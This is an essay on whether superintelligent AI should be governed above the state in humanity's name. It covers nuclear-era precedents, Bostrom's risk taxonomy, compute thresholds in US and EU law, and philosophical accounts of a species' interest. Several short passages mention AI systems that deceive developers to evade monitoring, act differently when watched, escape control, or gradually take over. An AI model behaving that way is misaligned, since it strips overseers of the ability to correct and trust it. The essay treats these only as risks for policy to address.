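# Governing superintelligence in the name of humanity: when a risk concerns the whole species, and who may speak for it

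## The argument and what it rests on

Each country usually regulates dangerous technologies itself. Some philosophers, scientists and campaigners argue that because superintelligent AI could harm humanity as a whole, an authority above the state should have a say in whether and how anyone builds it. Scientists and political writers made the same argument about nuclear weapons from 1945 onwards, and much of today's wording comes from them.

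Three cases show what "humanity as a whole" is supposed to add. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take the wrong dose of a drug, and the dose damages her liver. She can sue, and a national regulator can make the company fix its product. Now suppose a group uses AI to break into the control systems of one country's power grid, and its hospitals lose power for a week. Many people may die, but the government survives, other countries can send help, and the police can look for the attackers. Finally, suppose a company loses control of an AI system far more capable than its makers, and the system kills everyone, or takes over so completely that people never again decide anything important. Nobody would be left unaffected to send help or pay compensation, and people in countries that never wanted the system would suffer the same fate as those who built it.

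### Terms

*Superintelligence* means AI that greatly exceeds human ability at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, three researchers then at Oxford, imagined cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, with early versions quickly building better ones. They assumed that this might happen within the century, without trying to prove that it will, and asked what would follow for policy.

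*Governance*, as they use the word, covers both what states do and the norms and arrangements that AI firms, investors and non-governmental organisations work out across borders. Governance above the state could therefore take forms other than a world government, such as a treaty with inspectors, or something as loose as a safety standard that the leading firms agree among themselves and any government could ignore.

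An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of serious harm to human civilization worldwide, from which recovery may be possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had drawn much the same line years earlier. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning how badly they would hurt each of them. His own examples fill the grid:

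| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | death |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

Bostrom used "terminal" to mean more than death, so it includes a life sentence in prison and the permanent enslavement of a people. By the same reasoning, a future in which everyone survives but machines permanently hold all the power belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. A Nazi-style empire that fell after ten years would be horrible, but it would not belong there because humanity could recover from it.

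The chatbot's bad advice belongs in the top row of this grid and the attack on the power grid in the middle row. Somewhere in the bottom row, a possible harm becomes so wide, severe and lasting that it concerns humanity as a whole and, on this argument, calls for governance above the state. The working label for this point is the "upper threshold".

### Six premises

Advocates seldom set the argument out step by step. Written down in full, it needs six premises:

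1. Superintelligence could cause a harm that falls on humanity as a whole.
2. Humanity has an interest in avoiding that harm.
3. The risk is large enough to act on.
4. States and firms pursuing their own interests will not reduce the risk enough.
5. What is at stake justifies the powers needed to reduce it.
6. Someone can exercise those powers with authority.

If all six hold, someone may govern superintelligence above the level of the state and in humanity's name.

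The first premise, that AI might kill everyone, gets most of the attention because extinction makes headlines. But a person can accept it and still reject the conclusion. She may reject premise 4 because she thinks the American and Chinese governments fear extinction enough to solve the problem between themselves. She may reject premise 5 because she thinks a body able to inspect every large data centre on Earth, and to shut some of them down, would be more dangerous than the AI. Or she may accept the need for inspectors but question who appointed them (premise 6). More evidence about AI would not by itself settle any of these disagreements.

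The usual argument for premise 4 is that developers are racing to reach superintelligence first. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this gives each developer a reason to spend less on safety research, refuse delays for testing, and avoid control methods that use a lot of computing power. The developers might all prefer that everyone go slowly, but one that slows down alone gives up the lead. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) adds that a gap in one country's rules can grow into a danger for every country. The report calls this the "barrel effect", presumably because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. Both points are good reasons to expect too little caution. But they don't show that governments would fail to stop the race, because the officials who could stop it would die in the accident too, and so have a reason to act.

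The argument depends heavily on premise 5, as a recent draft treaty shows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people had found ways to make it safe. The drafters admit that the world would forgo useful AI in the meantime and that the agreement would open some routes to authoritarian rule, though they judge that danger smaller than the one on the present course.

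The sixth premise is a problem for AI companies as well as for their would-be regulators. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), prominent researchers have argued that nobody may build superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent, because building it endangers people who never agreed to the risk. If nobody can give that consent on humanity's behalf, the companies don't have it. But this doesn't rescue the premise, because a company's lack of permission to build something does not give any particular body permission to stop it by force.

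### From nuclear weapons to AI

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, an appeal about nuclear war published on 9 July 1955, already contains most of the argument's premises. It is named after the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein. Its eleven signatories, nearly all of them scientists, wrote as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt". They distinguished two levels of harm. If bombs killed everyone in London, New York and Moscow, the world might recover in a few centuries. But a war with many hydrogen bombs could spread radioactive dust so widely that nobody would be left to recover. The experts they had consulted considered this outcome possible but not certain, and the signatories thought that possibility was reason enough to act.

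The signatories acknowledged that premise 2 has a weakness, because the word "mankind" feels vague and abstract, and people scarcely grasp that the danger is to themselves, their children and their grandchildren. So to move their readers, they restated the interest of the species as the interests of living people and their families.

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto supports premise 4 by arguing that a ban on the bomb would not survive the outbreak of war. Both sides would start making bombs again at once, since a side that held back would lose. The manifesto concludes that war itself must be abolished, which would demand "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". The physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie signed with the reservation that everyone must agree to these limitations and that they must serve everyone's interests. His reservation, printed as a footnote, introduces premise 6. The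 closing resolution proposes no new authority and only urges existing governments to settle their disputes peacefully.

Other writers of the period went further. Van Munster and Sylvest, in *Reclaiming nuclear politics?* (2014), group Russell with the philosopher Günther Anders, the political scientist John Herz and the critic Lewis Mumford as "nuclear realists". The label is modern, and the four never formed a school. All four believed that a state could no longer protect its people by arming itself, so security had to reach beyond the nation. Anders described the change by adapting the old saying that all men are mortal. Total war and the Holocaust, he argued, had made all men exterminable, and the bomb had now made mankind as a whole exterminable.

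Russell and Herz disagreed about what to do. Russell wanted a world government with a monopoly of force, and wrote of it in 1954, "We must submit to it, or die." He compared its opponents to fifteenth-century barons who resisted the power of national governments. Van Munster and Sylvest think he sometimes came close to sacrificing liberty for order. Herz took nearly the opposite approach. He wanted the superpowers first to reduce the immediate danger by limiting their aims and coexisting, and he wanted people's loyalties to widen before anyone argued over institutions. He also warned that states could exploit universalist language for their own purposes. In *On Human Survival* (1988), he still held that politics now decided the fate "of mankind as a whole".

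Lewis Jones, in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025), recalls that even hard-headed theorists of national power such as the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr and the international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau came to consider some form of world government the answer to the nuclear danger. Lewis Jones treats them as forerunners of what Sears and others now call existential security, which replaces the state with humanity as the thing to protect.

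Many people had believed for decades that a nuclear war could kill everyone, but according to *The fate of extinction arguments*, a reply to the American writer Jonathan Schell, nobody had supported the belief with a detailed scientific argument until Schell did. For a generation, people had accepted Premise 1 because experts said it was true. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Schell argued that damage to the ecosphere threatened the species more than blast and fallout did, because it might leave the planet unfit for people. He did not claim to know that this would happen, but he thought the uncertainty created by some twenty thousand megatons of nuclear explosives was bad enough.

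Schell also brought future generations into premise 2, a subject the Manifesto had barely touched. He asked his readers to compare two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions, but a few million people survive and perhaps one day repopulate the Earth. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so nobody dies early but the species dies out. Only the second involves the loss of all future generations, which Schell called a "second death". He also recognised a difficulty, asking who the victim would be if cancelling those generations were a crime.

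His argument for premise 3 was bolder and less convincing. He argued that the stake in extinction is infinite and that a fraction of infinity is still infinity, so morally people must treat a possible extinction as a certain one. This reasoning cannot rank two policies. If the loss is infinite, multiplying it by the chance of extinction gives the same result whether that chance is one in a million or one in two. The reasoning therefore cannot help a government decide whether a costly treaty is worth signing.

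Schell compared the system of sovereign states to a polluting factory. The system provides national sovereignty, which its users want, but may extinguish the species as a side effect. He concluded that nations must disarm completely and "relinquish sovereignty". But he was wary of power. He imagined a council that the people of the Earth had empowered to do whatever survival required. It destroys the weapons, the factories that make them, the factories that make those factories, and finally the blueprints, but it fails because people still know the physics. He also thought a movement for survival should not break the ordinary rules of political life, because once it started "no rule would go unbroken". He left the design of a new political system to others.

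People in the Soviet Union could not speak freely, so Schell wrote that in the meantime public opinion in the free countries "would have to represent public opinion in all countries". A page earlier, he urges the movement to behave with the modesty of a small minority.

Bostrom's 2002 paper applied the argument to AI. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways this could happen. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the matter of the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He put the chance of an existential disaster from all causes at no less than 25 percent, and called this a subjective opinion. The usual way of managing risk, seeing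 what goes wrong and then fixing it, would not work because nobody would be left to fix it.

Bostrom drew on economics for premise 4. Safety from extinction is a global public good, which means everyone benefits whether or not they contribute, so too few people contribute. He went well beyond Schell on premise 5. He wrote that respect for sovereignty was no excuse for inaction, and that if a country insisted on developing a technology likely to destroy the world, others might have to attack it first. They should try persuasion before force, use no more force than necessary, and perhaps compensate the country's people. He expected the attacker to be a powerful nation or a coalition, acting for its own good and the common good. He based its right to act on necessity, which leaves open who decides whether an attack is necessary.

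Two points in Bostrom's 2002 paper fit poorly with present-day campaigns. He counted a permanent halt to technological development as an existential disaster, so by his definition a permanent ban on superintelligence might itself be the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. He also wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because it could help people deal with other dangers such as nanotechnology.

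Eleven years later Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), described existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity, and argued that on many theories of value even a fairly small reduction in them has enormous expected value. Expected value is the size of a gain multiplied by its probability. If the stake is vast but finite, a 2 percent risk is twice as bad as a 1 percent risk, so risks can again be ranked by probability, which Schell's infinite stake had made impossible. But the answer now depends on how much the lives of people who do not yet exist should count.

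By late 2026 the argument had reached parliaments and the United Nations. The House of Lords had debated a moratorium on superintelligence, and tens of thousands of people had signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls and asked for practical solutions. In September 2026, Robinson and Üzümcü's *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) grouped AI with nuclear weapons and infectious disease as a global risk to govern, and Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) called for an outright ban. In November, with the head of Meta warning that superintelligence was on its way, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quoted a US congresswoman who asked how many more of the industry's own engineers and scientists would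 have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated it.

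## Which harms count as harms to humanity as a whole

The argument's first premise is that superintelligence could harm humanity as a whole. Whether that is true depends on which harms count. Killing everyone obviously would, but many of the disasters people worry about are smaller, slower or stranger, and some legislators have set the threshold so low that the casualties of one train crash would meet it.

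### Three dimensions

Bostrom's grid has only two dimensions, scope and intensity, with the chance of recovery included in the meaning of "terminal". It helps to make recovery a third dimension, because the hardest cases depend on it. The three dimensions are then how many people a harm affects, how badly it affects each of them, and whether recovery is possible. As a first attempt, we can say that a harm crosses the upper threshold when it affects everyone or nearly everyone, deprives each of them of life or something of similar importance, and makes recovery impossible.

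A threshold such as "more than a billion deaths" would be easy to state, but a count of deaths alone can't identify harms to humanity as a whole. Nearly all of the eight billion people now alive will be dead in a hundred years or so, and nobody calls that a catastrophe for the species, because their children and grandchildren will take their place. If the same eight billion died this afternoon, the death count would be identical, but there would be no more people. Schell's sterilising substance would also end the species, without killing anyone early. So the rule must also account for, at least, how quickly the deaths come and what is left afterwards.

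### What the law counts

American state legislators have counted bodies anyway. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the Californian law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that month. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

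- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

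The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this definition. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* found the two definitions identical. The Illinois General Assembly's later *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same figures and list of conduct, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

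Congress set a much higher bar in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of *Title 6* of the U.S. Code. The Act defines "existential risk" as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This is narrower than Bostrom's definition because it excludes a future in which everyone survives in permanent slavery. A second term, "global catastrophic risk", covers events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Although a risk to 51 people can lead to a fine elsewhere in American law, this Act mainly tells the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of existential and global catastrophic risks, and to report to Congress within a year and then every ten years.

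The European Union's central term, "systemic risk", has no casualty threshold. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread at scale. "The society as a whole" sounds close to "humanity as a whole", but the definition concerns the European market and could cover a model that killed nobody. A separate term, "serious incident", applies from one death or one case of serious harm to a person's health.

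Fifty people are about one in 160 million of the world's roughly eight billion people. The same fraction of the United States would be two people. The alternative trigger, $1 billion in damage, is about 12.5 cents per person worldwide.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains the definition, including its low casualty threshold, in terms of "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. A search engine might lead someone to a list of deadly pathogens. A frontier model could also explain how to make a new one, which until recently took an expert. On this reasoning, the list of conduct mainly determines which risks the definition covers, and the casualty figure only excludes minor cases.

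The figure of 50 people was probably a product of bargaining, not of any discovery about how many people must be harmed before the harm concerns humanity as a whole. An earlier version of the California bill set the bar at more than 100 people, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the New York bill originally referred to 100 serious injuries, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Oddly, California's figure fell while the bill's supporters were weakening much of the rest to satisfy its opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue at which the heavier duties begin from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

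A better reason than bargaining for a low bar is that a regulator has to act before the worst happens. A model that can help someone release a germ that kills 51 people can quite possibly help with one that kills millions, and the difference may come down to which germ the attacker picks. A regulator who waited for an incident on the scale of extinction would act too late. This is presumably why the duty to report starts even lower than the definition of catastrophic risk. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, developers must report a loss of control that injures even one person. Even when nobody is hurt, they must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

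A state legislature also doesn't need to talk about the species, because it answers to its residents, and the deaths of 50 of them are reason enough to legislate. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, the Springfield Business Journal quoted him complaining that Congress and the president ought to pass similar laws but were unwilling. He was defending state action on the ground that the federal government had failed to act.

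These laws are a clear counterexample to some people's view that only a species-scale harm can justify special rules for AI, if "special rules" means any rules that apply to AI developers and not to everyone else. The reasons for the laws are good, but the rules are mild. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, report incidents and pay a fine if they break the rules, and Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028. The original New York bill would have barred a company from releasing a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", but the amended act relies on disclosure instead. A more defensible version of the view is that more drastic powers require a worse harm to justify them.

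Even governance above the state doesn't always require a risk of catastrophe. Governments have agreed on international rules for post and air traffic because the rules are useful, and they could do the same for AI testing now. The upper threshold matters when somebody wants to bind a state that has not agreed to the rules, or to hold a state to an agreement it wants to leave. A high threshold makes more sense for these cases than for the much broader question of when AI needs special treatment.

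### Outcome, capability or compute

Even if everyone agreed on which harms cross the upper threshold, an inspector would still need a way to choose which AI systems to inspect. She could choose by the outcome people fear, by what a system can do, or by how much computing power went into training it.

People care about the outcome, but nobody can observe it in advance. Under a phrase like "foreseeable and material risk", the company's experts and the regulator's experts end up arguing over forecasts. A court can decide who was right after a cyberattack, but no court would exist after extinction. A rule based on outcomes also has to say how likely the outcome must be, which is a separate problem.

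*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short statement by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, used capability as its main test. They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They proposed three ways to prepare.

They wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project for many of them to join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. They also expected that the world would eventually need an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict deployment.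 It could monitor projects partly by tracking computing power and energy use. Companies might adopt some of these rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then impose them. Researchers also had to learn how to make a superintelligence safe, which the three described as an open question.

They added that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to arrange this. They rejected halting development because they thought the benefits were too large, the cost of development was falling every year, and a halt would need something like global surveillance, which might not work anyway.

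The three were equally definite that the authority should concentrate on existential risk and let countries decide matters such as what an AI may say. They thought companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They also thought the systems of 2023 carried risks similar to those of other Internet technologies, and that regulating these systems in the same way as superintelligence would weaken the effort to govern superintelligence.

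It is not clear whether OpenAI meant to exempt these systems only from international licences and audits, or from national ones too. If it meant only international ones, the exemption follows from the upper threshold, because an international authority has no reason to regulate a system that cannot do harm on a large enough scale. If it meant national ones too, the exemption doesn't follow, because a country might have good reasons to audit a system that could never threaten the species, just as it inspects restaurants. OpenAI also gave no figure for where the exemption ends, though it placed the systems then on the market within it. Its worry about diluting oversight is reasonable, since an inspector with five hundred chatbots to check will have less time for the one project that could threaten humanity, but the company also had a commercial interest in where the exemption ended.

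Capability is also hard to measure early enough. Someone has to build a model before anyone can test what it can do, and if it is dangerous enough, a test after training comes too late. Even then, the model may behave differently when someone is watching. The expert group that Newsom convened on frontier AI warned, in a passage the Californian committee quoted, that sufficiently capable systems may develop deceptive behaviours and circumvent oversight. Under SB 53, large developers also write the capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks.

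The EU has a different problem because it defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to other models, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Some model will therefore always qualify, even if every model is harmless. A dangerous model could also stop qualifying when better ones appear, although it is exactly as dangerous as before.

Training compute looks like a much firmer basis for a threshold. All three American states set theirs at 10^26 calculations. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25, a tenth as much, has high-impact capabilities. The draft treaty to postpone superintelligence also sets its limits in compute. A company can work out before a training run whether it will cross the threshold, and an outsider has some chance of checking. The Californian law requires the state's Department of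 Technology to weigh these advantages in its annual review of the definitions.

Compute is only a stand-in for a model's abilities, though. In the preamble to the EU AI Act, legislators wrote that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of what a model can do, but compute becomes a worse predictor as engineers improve their methods. If engineers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to build today would take 10^25 in a little over three years, well below the American threshold. The Californian committee acknowledged this problem. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, partly because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

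The threshold can also cover too many models, because fairly ordinary ones cross it as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted the European threshold raised to ease the burden on their own firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising it and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. The European Commission had still not committed to an update, he wrote, although Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when necessary.

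No single compute threshold can fix both of these failures. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because dangerous models then need less compute. But as chips get cheaper, harmless models use more compute, which is a reason to raise it.

The law's thresholds also have smaller problems. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions critics who worry that companies will stop just short of the 10^26 compute threshold or structure their business to keep revenue under $500 million. The article also says that the compute threshold is orders of magnitude above any current training run, yet that five to eight companies already fall under the law. These claims are hard to reconcile, and if policy specialists can't tell which models exceed the threshold, it is harder to check than it looks. California's count also leaves out the computing power used to run a finished model,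 so ten thousand copies working together count for no more than one.

A compute threshold is still useful because it helps inspectors decide where to look first, while there is still time to intervene. But they can't use it to determine whether what they find could harm humanity as a whole.

### Hard cases

Five invented cases test the first attempt at a definition. The last two columns of the table give the likely answers under American law, assuming a frontier model was to blame in each case.

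| Case | How many people | How badly | Way back? | "Existential" under the 2022 Act? | "Catastrophic" under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI steals 13 cents from everyone | all | trivially | yes | no | yes, if it counts as one incident |
| Attack wipes out one small nation | one people | death | no | no | yes |
| Permanent world dictatorship, no deaths | all | loss of freedom | no | no | probably not |
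| Slow loss of human control | all | loss of any say | no | no, unless people die out | no, because there is no single incident |
| Plague kills 99 percent | nearly all | death | yes, for the survivors' descendants | no | yes |

The theft comes to just over $1 billion, so it could count as a catastrophe under California law, although hardly any of the victims would notice. The permanent dictatorship probably would not count. These results are reasonable for a public safety law, but a definition of harm to humanity should not produce them. Severity has to be judged person by person, because small losses add up to large totals across eight billion people. A software fault that wasted one minute of everybody's time would use up about 15,000 years of human life in total, but the harm to each person would be trivial.

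Suppose an AI-designed weapon kills everyone in a small nation of half a million people. The harm to them is total and permanent, but they are one in 16,000 of the world's population, so Bostrom's grid classes genocide as local in scope. Many readers will object that such a crime concerns all of humanity, and it does in the sense that everyone has reason to care about it. But the case for governing superintelligence above the state depends on people in every country being in danger themselves and therefore deserving a say. If having reason to care were enough, an outside authority could claim a role in responding to any atrocity anywhere. There is a serious case for that too, but it is older and not specific to superintelligence.

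The dictatorship affects everyone and is assumed never to end. It is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but at most a global catastrophe under the 2022 Act, because humanity does not go extinct. SB 53 counts deaths and property damage, and the dictatorship may cause neither. The law also expressly excludes the risk if the dictator took power through lawful activity of the federal government.

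The weakest part of this case is the claim that the dictatorship would be permanent. Past empires have fallen even when their rulers expected them to last forever. AI might change that, because a ruler with loyal machines would no longer depend on soldiers, who can refuse orders. Even so, calling a dictatorship permanent is a forecast about many centuries, and no evidence available at the start could confirm it. It also seems strange to make permanence decide whether a dictatorship counts as a harm to humanity as a whole, since a regime that fell after 300 years would have been as good as permanent for the roughly twelve generations who lived and died under it.

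In the fourth case, nobody may be able to say when the harm happened. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* route, a superintelligence abruptly causes an event that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects for good. Much of the literature is about this route, and Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". On the *accumulative* route, many smaller disruptions caused by AI build up over a long time and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until one more shock sets off an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together may change the climate irreversibly.

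The mechanisms differ as well. On the decisive route, one system controls all the important infrastructure and uses it to pursue its own goal, and nothing is strong enough to stop it. On the accumulative route, there are many AI systems, each connected to only some parts of society. Damage starts locally and spreads, and problems in one area worsen problems in another. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2035 in which convincing fakes have made it nearly impossible to tell what is real, criminals attack networks through household devices, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch everyone, automated trading destabilises the markets, and people no longer trust the press or public institutions. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.

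A Californian regulator could count that last attack as a single incident. Many of the earlier harms would fall outside the definition, although on Kasirzadeh's account they make the attack so destructive. Even without a final attack, officials and managers could hand over decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they find they can no longer take them back. This would be a loss for everyone, even if AI never replaced people altogether.

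The first attempt at a definition allows for this case, since it doesn't require a single event. But Kasirzadeh's account has two weaknesses as a basis for governance. First, the collapse has to be unrecoverable, and a list of ordinary harms, however long, does not show that it would be. She proposes ways to look for the critical point, such as expert consensus and constant monitoring, but leaves estimating it to other work. Second, if fakes, surveillance and unstable markets can add up to an existential risk, an authority with a mandate over existential risk can claim a role in all of them. OpenAI did not want such a body to regulate what an AI may say, but on the accumulative view, false and manipulative statements by AI are one source of the risk.

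Kasirzadeh concludes that anyone governing existential risk must pay close attention to these social risks. This is convincing as advice about what to study and monitor, but treating it as a grant of power would remove the limit that the upper threshold was supposed to provide. A country can also address most of the early harms on her list by itself, for instance by restricting its own police's use of surveillance. The case for an outside authority begins when one country's loss of control would cause the others to lose control too.

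The plague kills 7.92 billion people, and the 80 million survivors slowly rebuild. Under the first definition, it does not cross the upper threshold because humanity can recover. The worst event in human history would then not count as a harm to humanity as a whole, which is absurd. The 2022 Act avoids this with its second category, global catastrophic risk. The upper threshold should cover that category too, at least where a harm would be grave for nearly everyone.

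It is better to ask whether a harm lasts for the people who suffer it, on the scale of a human life, than to ask only whether the species could recover. The dead do not recover, and neither do twelve generations who live under a dictator. By this test, the plague, the 300-year dictatorship and a lasting loss of human control all cross the upper threshold, while the thirteen-cent theft does not. The test does not settle how much worse it would be to kill everyone than to kill ninety-nine percent of people. Some people think that killing the last one percent would be far worse than killing the other ninety-nine, because it would also end everything that might have come after. Others think that it would add only the harm of 80 million more deaths.

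## What it could mean for a species to have an interest

Whether killing the last one percent of people would be much worse than killing the other ninety-nine depends on who, or what, loses when a species ends. Premise 2 is that humanity has an interest in avoiding such a harm. Almost everyone agrees, but they can mean quite different things by it. These differences hardly matter until someone has to trade a risk of extinction against something else people want, and then they matter a great deal. Superintelligence forces that trade because it might kill everyone but might also cure cancer.

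A species-level interest could be any of these four things:

- **The total.** Add up what happens to each person alive today.
- **The shared interest.** Count only what is good for every living person.
- **All generations.** Count everyone who will ever live, including people not yet born.
- **Humanity's own value.** Treat humanity's continuing as good in itself, apart from any benefit to anyone.

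### The case for each

The main advantage of treating humanity's interest as the sum of individual interests is that it doesn't require the species to have a separate interest of its own. Eight billion people exist, all of them can suffer and die, and a death in Lagos counts as much as a death in California. The sum also gives a regulator something to measure. Its weakness is that it can rise even when most people become worse off.

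The shared interest avoids this, because a policy that sacrifices some people for others doesn't qualify. Everyone shares an interest in breathable air and in not dying in an AI disaster. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler adds a less obvious shared interest. He asks you to imagine that you will live out your normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He expects that you would still be horrified, and that much of what you do would start to seem pointless, such as spending thirty years on a cancer treatment that nobody will live to use. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that in one specific sense humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. People know that they will die and still care about their work and their friends, but he thinks the imminent end of the human race would make that much harder.

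If Scheffler is right, living people have a personal stake in the strangers who come after them, and we can say so without working out what we owe the unborn. But he is guessing at how people would react, and the guess may not hold for everyone. Someone who lives for fishing, for example, might go on fishing. The philosopher Toby Handfield also thinks that the main reasons to prolong the species come from particular attachments and projects, those of the last few generations, and that the impartial reasons will probably come to favour ending it.

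The case for counting all generations starts from a puzzle in Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. Survival means that others will outlive them, but why is that so important? One answer, which Mogensen attributes to Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) among others, is that the future could contain an enormous number of good lives. A woman born in 2300 would feel pain and joy as keenly as anyone alive now, and her date of birth seems a poor reason to ignore her.

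Extinction would not hurt a future person who never exists because of it, which made it hard for Schell to say who the victim would be. On the person-affecting view, the only people who count are those who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Hardly any future people meet that condition when we are choosing whether there will be any. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to the assumption that people who might never exist cannot be harmed by not existing. An impersonal view avoids the problem by holding that a world with more good lives is better, whether or not the missing people are victims. But it also seems to give us a reason to produce as many happy children as possible, and many people who fear extinction don't believe we have one.

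Johann Frick argues in *On the survival of humanity* (2017) that humanity has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response. According to Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, he has in mind our capacity for language, reason, art and science, our sensitivity to moral reasons and our sense of history. Someone who treasures a thing wants it to last but doesn't necessarily want more of it, as a person who loves the Great Sphinx can want it preserved without wanting a second one.

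Finneron-Burns replies that the Sphinx is a poor comparison because humans die. Humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if somebody keeps planting trees. This seems to me compatible with the original point, since replacing trees is still very different from planting as many as the land will hold. She also raises the harder question of what has to survive. She imagines a catastrophe that leaves one couple alive, a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, and a world in which every life is wretched. Humans still exist in all three cases, but she thinks humanity has ended. Frick partly agrees, writing that we have reason to want humanity to flourish, rather than to see that it "grimly soldiers on".

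Ord partly shares this view. As Finneron-Burns reads him, he treats humanity as something that continues while the people in it come and go, and he worries about the loss of "our potential". She points out that she is forty and will never perform at the Royal Opera House, yet his "our" includes her. If humanity is separate from its members in this way, its interests can conflict with theirs. For example, people might have to live much poorer lives for centuries so that the species could last longer.

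### Whether humanity can want anything

Finneron-Burns says that writers often treat humanity almost as a corporate entity. A company can have an interest that none of its employees has, such as keeping a trademark. Could humanity also have an interest that no individual person has?

The standard account of such groups is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. On their account, a group is an agent if it forms beliefs about the world, has goals, and can act on the goals in the light of the beliefs. The group also has to keep its views reasonably consistent, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose three countries vote on superintelligence, and each supports a ban only if it thinks both that the technology is dangerous and that a ban would work:

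| | Is it dangerous? | Would a ban work? | Ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | yes | yes | yes |
| Country B | yes | no | no |
| Country C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

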